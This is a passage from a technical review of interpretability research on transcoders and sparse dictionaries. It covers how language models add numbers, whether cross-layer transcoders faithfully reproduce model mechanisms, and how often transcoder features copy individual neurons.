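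An explanation can be shorter than the number of features suggests. One sentence can describe all 100 last-digit entries: each pair of last digits has a feature that promotes the last digit of the sum. But that sentence is short only because it states a general rule, which the dictionary doesn't contain and the researcher has to notice.

The two accounts are harder to compare on how well they fit the models' output, because researchers tested them on different models and with different measures. Neither account is complete. Keeping only the 28 neurons in Llama's layer 18 reduces accuracy somewhat even when every other layer is intact, and the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which they could not describe in terms of Fourier components. Such features could account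 for part of what the circles don't explain.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that the failed prompts had more matching neurons on average, the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed where table entries were missing. Those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, which is consistent with a bag of heuristics but doesn't let us predict which sums will fail. If the circle account is right, a wrong answer should often keep the properties that undamaged circles encode, such as parity. Bolton and colleagues saw this in one small Qwen model's multiplication, but a bag that contains heuristics for odd and even numbers would produce the same pattern.

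Interventions are more informative, but they require care. The table account predicts that disabling the 6 + 9 case will not affect 36 + 58. Removing a transcoder feature doesn't test this prediction, because the feature is inactive on 36 + 58 and removing it there would change nothing however the model adds. Nikankin and colleagues assigned neurons to heuristics partly by which prompts activated them, so their ablations have some of the same weakness. The circle account makes the riskier prediction that a few components will affect every kind of sum, and Feucht and colleagues confirmed it for plain addition, months, weekdays and hours.

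Describing addition as rotation around circles also predicts the answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs no one has examined, whereas a table gives no prediction for a pair until someone looks up its entry. This is good evidence for rotation in a small network trained on 30% of the possible pairs, since a table of the training examples couldn't supply the other 70%. It is much weaker evidence in a language model, which must have seen all 100 pairs of last digits many times during training.

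### A table entry made of waves

A single set of circles can support both descriptions. As an illustration, suppose that a feature reads the last digits of a and b from circles of periods 10, 5 and 2, and adds up how close they are to 6 and 9:

score = Σ [cos(2π(a − 6)/T) + cos(2π(b − 9)/T)], for T = 10, 5 and 2

This reading is linear because cos(2π(a − 6)/T) is a fixed weighted sum of cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). A matching digit contributes 1 on each circle, for a total of 3, while any other digit contributes at most 0.5 in total.

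| Last digits of a and b | From a | From b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 6 and 8 | 3.00 | 0.12 | 3.12 |
| 8 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 and 6 | −2.12 | −2.12 | −4.24 |

No other pair scores more than 3.5, so with a threshold of 4 the feature is active only for 6 and 9. Its grid plot then shows separate dots and no visible wave. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 adds eight pairs, in which one digit matches and the other differs by an even number. The waves are the same at both thresholds, so the threshold alone determines whether the feature looks like one entry in a table or a coarser rule.

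The table can also reproduce the circles if the feature writes the position of 5 on each circle and 99 more features, one for each of the other pairs, write the positions of their own sums. For whole numbers, these hundred features give exactly the same output as rotation. The outputs differ only if someone moves a number to a point between two whole numbers on a circle. Rotation would then move the answer smoothly, while the table entry would keep writing in the same direction, more and more weakly, until its score fell below the threshold.

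This doesn't establish that Claude's 6 + 9 feature works this way, but Ameisen and colleagues think their results are compatible with circles. They describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. Some of the grid plots resemble those of neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled as sums of waves with a threshold.

### Transcoders for Llama's addition layer

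One way to test whether circles and table entries can be two views of one mechanism is to train a transcoder on a layer where researchers have already found the circles. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer with the 28 addition neurons. They examined two published transcoders, with 32,768 and 131,072 features, and trained one of their own with 262,144. They selected features as Feucht and colleagues had selected the neurons, by how strongly each one writes to the subspace that holds the answer.

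This gave 48, 87 and 50 features respectively, so the widest dictionary did not divide the work most finely. The selected features covered the same periods as the neurons. Of the 87 features, 63 wrote in nearly the same direction as one of the known neurons, and their grid plots closely resembled the neurons' plots (average correlation 0.78). The other 24 matched less well, and only ten of them were active on addition prompts. The table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's output.

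| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| All 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 that match neurons | 75.2% |
| The 63, with their contributions reversed | 43.7% |
| The other 24 | no noticeable change |

Removing the selected features was therefore almost as damaging as removing the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 63 features matching neurons carry the causal effect and that the other 24 are artifacts of incomplete training. The results only partly support this. Removing the 63 alone causes a loss of 19 points and removing the 24 alone causes none, but removing both groups causes a loss of 64 points. Perhaps the 24 duplicate enough of what the 63 do to limit the damage when the 63 are missing, in which case they are not entirely irrelevant.

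In this layer, at least, most of the relevant transcoder features were approximate copies of the neurons that together form the circles, so the transcoders did not replace the circles with a separate table of digit pairs. But the selection would have missed features that write elsewhere, and the cross-layer transcoder for Claude may divide addition differently.

### Scoring an explanation by its length

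For small networks, researchers have turned the preference for shorter explanations into an exact measure. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add modulo 59 by the pizza method. It measures an explanation by how much computation it takes to check its claims about the MLP layer on all possible inputs. Earlier work had established what the layer does by running it on every pair of numbers. By this measure, the resulting list of outputs explains nothing about how the layer works, because checking it requires repeating all the original computation.

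With N inputs, m neurons and d residual stream dimensions, checking the list takes on the order of N × m × d steps. The researchers aimed for m × d + N, about the work of reading each weight and each input once. There are 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59, so the reduction is large even for a small network.

The explanation that achieves this treats the layer as a way of estimating an area. Each of the 512 neurons works mainly with one circle. Let w be the angle of one step on that circle and s = w(a + b)/2, half the angle of the sum. Apart from a scale factor, a neuron with its own offset φ adds the following to the score of each candidate answer c:

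ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

The offset in the second factor is twice the offset in the first, a pattern that held almost exactly in the trained weights. The neurons' offsets are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. Over a full turn, the exact area is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

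Replacing s + φ with θ turns the second factor into cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). The integral then separates into a constant, 2/3, times cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer. This one formula explains hundreds of neurons that have no obvious meaning individually.

Yip and colleagues used the formula to bound how far the layer's output could be from the ideal, without running the layer on every pair. They counted a bound as meaningful if the relative error was below 100%, which is a lenient threshold. Part of their account is still a table. ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|, and the x term contributes nothing to the integral, so they store its effect on the 59 candidate answers separately for each number. That table has one column per number rather than per pair, so it is much smaller than the full list.

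The measure comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which describes tests on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Each proof guaranteed a minimum accuracy for a network. Proofs tended to be longer when they used less knowledge of the mechanism, and shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the strength of the guarantee to measure accuracy and the shortness of the proof to measure simplicity. A good explanation improves the best available trade-off between the two.

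A full table would give an exact guarantee but take the most work to check, while a rotation formula would give a looser guarantee with less work. The difference matters little for the last digits of a sum, because there are only 100 cases to check. But the table grows with the square of the modulus, so Llama's largest circle, which has a period of 100, already requires 10,000 pairs. A proof about Llama would also have to cover everything outside the 28 neurons.

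### Facts and levels of description

Part of the disagreement is about the right level of description. We expect a neuron to do the same thing whether we call it a parity heuristic or a component of period 2. Similarly, Llama can have a few dozen addition neurons and those neurons can implement a handful of rotations. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes both models in similar terms. It treats Claude's paths for 36 + 59 as complementary parts of one computation, because neither "near 92" nor "ends in 5" determines the answer alone. Each of Llama's circles also leaves the answer ambiguous, but together they determine it.

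Whether to call the adder an "algorithm" is less a matter of taste, because the word suggests reliability on new cases. Queloz and Beckmann see Llama's adder as a general procedure that gives reason to trust the model on untested sums, as long as the model uses the procedure and it controls the answer. Nikankin and colleagues emphasize that a bag of heuristics doesn't generalize perfectly. Measuring accuracy on new kinds of sums can settle that disagreement, although a wrong answer may come from a fault outside the adder, as it often did when Llama answered questions about months.

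Experiments can settle other questions. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers to explain addition in Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues found 28 especially important ones in a single layer of a closely related model. These counts measure different things, but researchers can test how much of addition depends on neurons outside the 28. They can also test whether Claude's lookup-table features read from circles. Ameisen and colleagues left the search for the underlying representation to future work. If circles are there, a researcher could move a number partway between two marks on a circle and see whether Claude's answer shifts smoothly or stays at 95 until the 6 + 9 feature switches off.

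## Whether a transcoder keeps the original mechanism

*Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which a replacement reaches its output by the same steps as the original. If a layer adds numbers by rotation, a transcoder could still reproduce the layer's output by looking up digit pairs in a table, and the attribution graph would then describe steps the model never takes. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can put a list in order, and the sorted list doesn't show which one a program used.

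A transcoder that uses different steps from the model's may also give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training text might still have learned a different function from the model's, and might fail badly on unusual text.

Sparse autoencoders carry less of this risk. If each feature has a clear meaning and the features together reconstruct an activation, they correctly describe what it contains, even if they are awkward for studying what the model does next. A transcoder also implies which inputs cause which outputs, and these implied causes can be wrong even when every feature is easy to interpret and its error is low. Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated this change when they adopted transcoders in 2024.

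An ordinary transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the model after every layer, using a single nonlinearity each time. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be running the same algorithm.

Olah separates faithfulness from *simplicity*, which concerns whether a transcoder describes a mechanism as cleanly as possible. For example, a model might represent a quantity along a curve, and many separate features might approximate that curve accurately. This description would be harder to understand than necessary, but not false. Olah considers faithfulness the more serious concern, though he thinks it is a matter of degree and that many objections to dictionaries involve both. If Claude adds by rotation, for instance, its lookup-table features fall short in both faithfulness and simplicity.

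### A feature that memorizes one input

Olah's toy example is a network that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learns almost exactly the two features per entry that appear in the formula. Olah then made one particular input recur in the training data:

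p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds the following to the output, where α and β are constants:

p × ReLU(α p · x − β)

This feature is active on p and outputs p, although the original network has no mechanism specific to p. The ordinary features for the first three entries also changed direction, so they were inactive on p.

To see the consequences in a simplified version with round numbers, suppose the memorizing feature computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2) and the ordinary feature for x_1 now computes ReLU(x_1 − 0.6(x_2 + x_3)), with similar changes for x_2 and x_3. The table shows the first three entries.

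| Input | Correct output | Transcoder's output | Active neurons in the network | Active features in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The transcoder uses two fewer active features whenever p occurs, but it makes errors on inputs such as (1, 1, 0). These errors add little to the loss if such inputs are rare.

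A transcoder learns such a feature only if an input recurs in its training data and the loss penalizes active features. Without the penalty, handling p with one feature would be no better than handling it with three. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether memorizing features formed.

Language models memorize some passages, and a faithful transcoder should have features for those. A memorizing feature in an attribution graph could therefore mean that the model memorized the text, or that only the transcoder did. Olah describes his note as very preliminary, and the example is far simpler than a language model. But transcoders for language models are also trained to be sparse, on text that usually contains repeated passages.

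### Comparing Jacobians

The network and the simplified transcoder both turn (1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1), but they respond differently to a small change. If the first entry rises to 1.1, the network gives (1.1, 1, 1) and the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The *Jacobian* collects all such responses in a matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. At p, with semicolons separating the rows, the two Jacobians are

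network: [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

transcoder: [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

In the network, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each output depends on all three.

The general form of a transcoder's Jacobian follows from writing the transcoder as a sum over features, with encoder vectors e_i and decoder vectors d_i:

TC(x) = Σ_i d_i ReLU(e_i · x + b_i) + c

Now change the input by a very small vector v. Inactive features remain at zero. The activation of each active feature changes by e_i · v, so its contribution to the output changes by d_i (e_i · v). Adding these changes gives

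J = Σ d_i e_iᵀ, summed over the active features

Each term is an *outer product*, a matrix containing the product of each entry of d_i with each entry of e_i. For the memorizing feature, both vectors are (1, 1, 1), so the matrix is all ones. Whatever v is, a single outer product can change the output only along d_i. A sum of k outer products can change the output only along combinations of k directions, so the sum's *rank*, the number of independent directions in which the output can change, is at most k. The rank of a transcoder's Jacobian therefore can't exceed the number of active features, as Lindsey and colleagues note. At p, the network's Jacobian has rank 3 and the transcoder's has rank 1.

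The same derivation applies to an MLP layer with ReLU neurons, which is why Olah considers the Jacobian a good summary of a layer's mechanism. Comparing weights directly would be misleading, because reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's reading weights and halving its writing weights, changes neither what the layer does nor its Jacobian. Jacobians for many inputs also show which neurons are active together.

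Researchers usually compare two Jacobians by treating each as a long list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similarity of only about 0.3 between a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B and the MLP. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders seemed to become less faithful as they grew. The limit on rank could account for part of the low score. If a layer responded equally strongly in 1,000 independent directions, a transcoder with 50 active features could score at most √(50/1,000), or about 0.22, even with the best possible directions. A low score means the transcoder misses much of how the layer responds to small changes, but the part it captures may be accurate.

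Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness across several layers by making the same changes in an 18-layer model and in its local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The size of the effects diverged more than their direction, especially with larger dictionaries. However, the influence of one feature on another in the attribution graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for predicting effects a few layers later, but much less so over many layers. The interventions in their case studies are a weaker test because they typically changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the layer where the effect was largest.

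### Training on the Jacobian

If unfaithful features have the wrong Jacobian, an obvious remedy is to penalize the difference during training:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between all the entries. Computing it directly would be very expensive, since a residual stream with 2,560 dimensions has a Jacobian with about 6.5 million entries for every token. Olah's *Jacobian matching* instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector v and compares the results. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then on average

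‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the example, the difference between the two matrices has zeros on the diagonal and six entries of size 1, so the right-hand side is 6. Each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random. For v = (1, 1, 1), the left-hand side is 2² + 2² + 2² = 12. For v = (1, −1, 1), it is 0² + 2² + 0² = 4. Two of the eight vectors give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is 6. During training, backpropagation can compute these products with little computation and without constructing the full matrices.

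Adding this term removed the memorizing feature from the toy transcoder, although the ordinary features for the entries in p were still slightly rotated. A transcoder could satisfy the new term without becoming more faithful. A feature with large weights and a very negative offset has a large effect on the Jacobian whenever it is active, but its activation is so small that it adds little to an L1 penalty. A tanh penalty makes it harder to satisfy the term this way.

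Olah doesn't think a transcoder's Jacobian should match the original layer's perfectly, because of superposition. Suppose a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts. When only that concept is present, we would expect the layer's Jacobian to show one strong response for it and nine weak ones for the other concepts. Copying the weak responses would add interference to the explanation. But in a real model, no one knows which responses are interference, so someone has to decide how close the match should be.

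### Two steps become one

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the original mechanism, because a feature can write directly to layers far beyond the one it reads. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network by hand to test whether this happens. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

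e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It is 1 only when both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features in each layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It replaced the two-step circuit with a lookup table that used only eight first-layer features. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct outputs for both layers. The other four were active when one of the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding outputs.

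A single feature can recognize one of the true combinations because ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. In the original network, the second layer uses the first layer's results, and breaking that connection destroys the answer. The transcoder's circuit has no such connection. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did recover the second step, since their second-layer feature read only e, f, g and h.

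The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, the cost of an active feature is

tanh(c ‖d‖ z)

where z is its activation and d is all its decoders joined end to end. The length of a joined vector grows slowly. If each decoder has length 1, writing to one layer gives a length of 1, and writing to four layers gives √4 = 2. With c and z both 1, the cost rises only from tanh(1) = 0.76 to tanh(2) = 0.96, while four separate features would cost 4 × 0.76 = 3.05. In a Top-k transcoder, the extra decoders cost nothing, because only the number of active features is limited. A one-step version of a deep computation may need many more features in total, but the penalty applies only to active ones, so a wide dictionary can hold a large table cheaply.

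### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same bias in GPT-2 small. They trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders under matched conditions, with 10,000 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

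They also traced the predictions of Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, using publicly available transcoders. With the per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed about equally to the model's top prediction. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution came from features in the first two layers.

Neither result proves that steps are missing. A cross-layer transcoder is supposed to replace a chain of similar features with one early feature, which would also shift activity towards the early layers. In Gemma, the two kinds of transcoder came from different projects, so other differences in training may have contributed to the result. Still, merging a chain can hide real interactions. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen analogy, Ameisen and colleagues also found Denmark and Copenhagen features that reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

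The per-layer and cross-layer graphs give different explanations for why Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software license. The per-layer graph has one group of features that promotes forms of the word "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its output features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model memorized the license.

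The verb features seem to correspond to something the model uses. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them moderately made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented license. This favors the per-layer explanation, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the cross-layer graph without knowing the true circuit.

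One reader of the study suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should do well on such a test, but argued that faithfulness requires more than passing it. For example, two programs can both multiply all numbers correctly even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.

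In the toy circuit, if all four features for the true combinations have weights like those in the formula above, together they give the same final answer as the two-step network for all inputs between −1 and 1. Testing inputs in that range would therefore not reveal the missing step. Blocking e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer would reveal it, because only the original network depends on them there. The circuits also differ on some inputs outside that range, such as a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, where the original gives 1 and the table gives 0.

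Another reader argued that a single layer can compute the whole expression, so a one-step transcoder might count as faithful. Lange replied that a transcoder should show how the original network solved the task, which took two steps, and that perfect reconstruction isn't its purpose. The same reader thought the license example might only show that the transcoder had missed one feature. Lange sees that omission as the point of the example, because the loss rewards transcoders for missing features in the middle layers.

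A possible remedy is to penalize the decoders for each layer separately, so that writing to four layers incurs about four times the penalty of writing to one. But a reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers, which would shorten the shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

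Shabalin and Piotrowski give further preliminary evidence from two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. This is consistent with unfaithful connections, but the same pattern could appear if a feature faithfully represented a combination of neurons.

The lookup-table features for 36 + 59 also came from a cross-layer transcoder, so the same bias may have affected them. But the bias evidently didn't remove every intermediate step, because the 6 + 9 feature feeds another feature for sums ending in 5.

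### A language model with known parts

The evidence is more favorable when a transcoder replaces a single layer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on *TinyStories*, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but is sparse by design, with only the eight most active neurons contributing on any token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known writing directions, the kind of structure sparse dictionaries are meant to recover.

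The neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss. When a language model used short descriptions of the neurons to predict whether they would be active on new texts, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary transformer and 50% for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. They then found the learned direction closest to each true one.

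| Measure | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized squared error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Average cosine with the true writing directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Average cosine with the true reading directions | 0.564 | – |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, although its task seems harder. The autoencoder is given the output it has to rebuild, and it could have done so perfectly because the output is a sparse sum. The transcoder isn't given the output, so it has to learn both when each neuron is active and what that neuron adds to the output. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this extra constraint rules out features that help reconstruction but don't correspond to the layer's computation.

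The transcoder also did better on every measure with four or 16 active features, and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, including the Matryoshka design. In these versions, its rule for choosing active features no longer matched the layer's, so the advantage doesn't depend on an identical architecture.

A transcoder can do better than an autoencoder and still not be faithful. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and 0.564 to about 56 degrees. Both are much better than chance, because the closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.24. But the transcoder explained 99% of the variance in the layer's output without closely recovering most of the directions. Perhaps it recovered the common neurons well and missed the rare ones, which barely affect the error but count equally in the average cosine.

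The test was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew the right number of features and the layer was already sparse. In a separate experiment, they trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate the sparse one. Most of each original neuron's activity appeared in about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron mixed about 150 of the originals. The new layer is much more like those in ordinary language models, but Korznikov and colleagues compared the dictionaries only on the sparse layer, so their results don't show whether a transcoder could recover the original 8,192 neurons from the new layer.

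## Transcoder features and the network's own neurons

In a layer that researchers had designed to be sparse, a transcoder learned rough copies of many neurons. Transcoders for ordinary language models also contain copies of neurons, and in later layers these copies often account for about half of all feature activity. If the most active features are copies of neurons, it is unclear what the other features contribute and whether replacing the neurons was necessary.

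### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned to learned features partly because they expected circuits of polysemantic neurons to be too large to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the expectation about size in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts were unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" rather than "do". For each prompt they measured m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on m, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average activations and computed

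faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

where m_none is the result with every neuron at its average. If the intact model gives 4, the fully averaged one 0 and the selected neurons 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. (This measures only whether a circuit preserves the output, so it is a weaker standard than mechanistic faithfulness.) About 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 in the model, brought it close to 1. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

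Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as their "neurons". Those coordinates are no more special than any others in the residual stream, and switching to the MLP's hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating effects closed the remaining gap. The method freezes attention patterns and rescaling factors, as attribution graphs do, and also halves the credit that passes through each product in a gated neuron. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, ordinary gradients credit each factor with 6, for a total of 12. Halving gives each factor 3, so the total matches the output of 6.

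The number of neurons needed to reproduce a computation also depends on how researchers choose them. Dunefsky and colleagues needed many more neurons than transcoder features to reproduce GPT-2's comparison of years, but they chose the neurons whose activations varied most, which may not be the ones that affect the answer most.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit had 257 neurons. Using automatic descriptions, they picked out 23 that fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had found the same groups among transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Choosing neurons for their meaningful descriptions can make a circuit look easier to interpret than it is, but interventions mostly supported the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group made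 the model name the capitals of other states, and suppressing any other group except "state" also changed the top answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Gemma 3 27B tends to produce distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron graph to find 41 neurons linked to this behavior, then reversed the neurons' writing directions and made them four times as long. The share of conversations that ended in a reply rated as clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks did not change.

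### Benchmarks that random features nearly pass

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated neurons using a standard set of tests for learned features. The table gives results for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The explanation score measures how well a short description predicts when a unit is active, and the probing score measures how well a few units detect a given concept.

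| Units | Explanation score | Probing score | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 |

Ignoring all but the ten most active neurons nearly closed the gap in explanations. But untrained neurons, shown in the last row, scored almost as well as trained ones on explanations and better than the top ten on probing, which makes the whole comparison less impressive. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found the same weakness in tests of autoencoders. Autoencoders with either their feature directions or their activation patterns restricted to random values scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90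 for fully trained ones. On artificial data, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't show that neurons and learned features describe a model equally well.

One of the researchers also read the top examples for 50 units of each kind, without knowing which kind each unit was. The researcher could interpret 27 transcoder features, 15 autoencoder features, 18 thinned-out neurons and 14 ordinary neurons. Much of the transcoder's lead came from features for particular words or punctuation marks. For broader concepts, the counts ranged only from 8 to 11.

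Ye and colleagues then compared the writing directions of features and neurons. Of the transcoder's 16,384 features, 3.2% had a cosine above 0.9 with some neuron, while 66% had no neuron with a cosine above 0.3. The transcoder may have broken neurons into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the layer doesn't have. Their measure probably understates the overlap because they compared features only with each neuron's positive direction, and a gated neuron can also have a negative activation, which makes it write in the opposite direction.

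### One neuron as two units

Shabalin and Piotrowski deal with this by splitting each neuron by sign. When a gated neuron is strongly active, its activation is roughly the product of its gate reading g and its up reading u:

g × u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

If g and u are both 3, the first square is 36, the second is 0 and the activation is 9. If g is 3 and u is −3, the squares swap values and the activation is −9. So when the two readings are similar in size, a strong positive activation depends mainly on their sum, and a strong negative one on their difference. Each neuron therefore gives two units, one that reads along the sum of the gate and up directions and writes the neuron's usual direction, and another that reads along their difference and writes the opposite direction. In the models examined, the gate and up directions are nearly perpendicular, as are their sum and difference. In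 most neurons, strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common.

A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, which give 20,480 signed units. Keeping only the strongest 64 or so units on each token makes the layer resemble a narrow Top-k transcoder that needed no training. This is a fairer baseline for a learned dictionary than the full layer with all its weak activations.

### How common neuron features are

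A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same signed unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski usually require a cosine of at least 0.7 for each, and sometimes 0.6. Both thresholds are far above chance, since a random direction in 2,560 dimensions would rarely have a cosine as high as 0.1 with even the closest of 20,480 units. In most of the transcoders they examined, neuron features form a cluster well separated from the other features.

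Neuron features also behave like their neurons. In one pair, the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active with an AUC of 0.9997. The AUC is the chance that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature is active than on one where it isn't. The median across neuron features was about 0.98. But in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron is among the strongest, as if the feature had a stricter threshold.

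The researchers looked for neuron features in 13 publicly available transcoders. The table shows seven of them, using the 0.7 threshold.

| Model | Share of dictionary, later half of layers | Share of active features, earlier half | Share of active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
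| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are on average more than ten times as active as other features. In seven of the 13 transcoders, they account for over half of the active features in the later half of the model. Two thirds of the way up the Gemma 3 models, with the 0.6 threshold, their share of active features rises from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Their share of the dictionary also grows with model size, mainly because all four Gemma dictionaries have 262,144 features per layer while the number of neurons triples.

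Gemma 3 4B has almost no neuron features in its first layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that early neurons are more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, however, have larger shares of neuron features in the earlier half of their layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, where they made up about 38%.

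### Testing the remaining features

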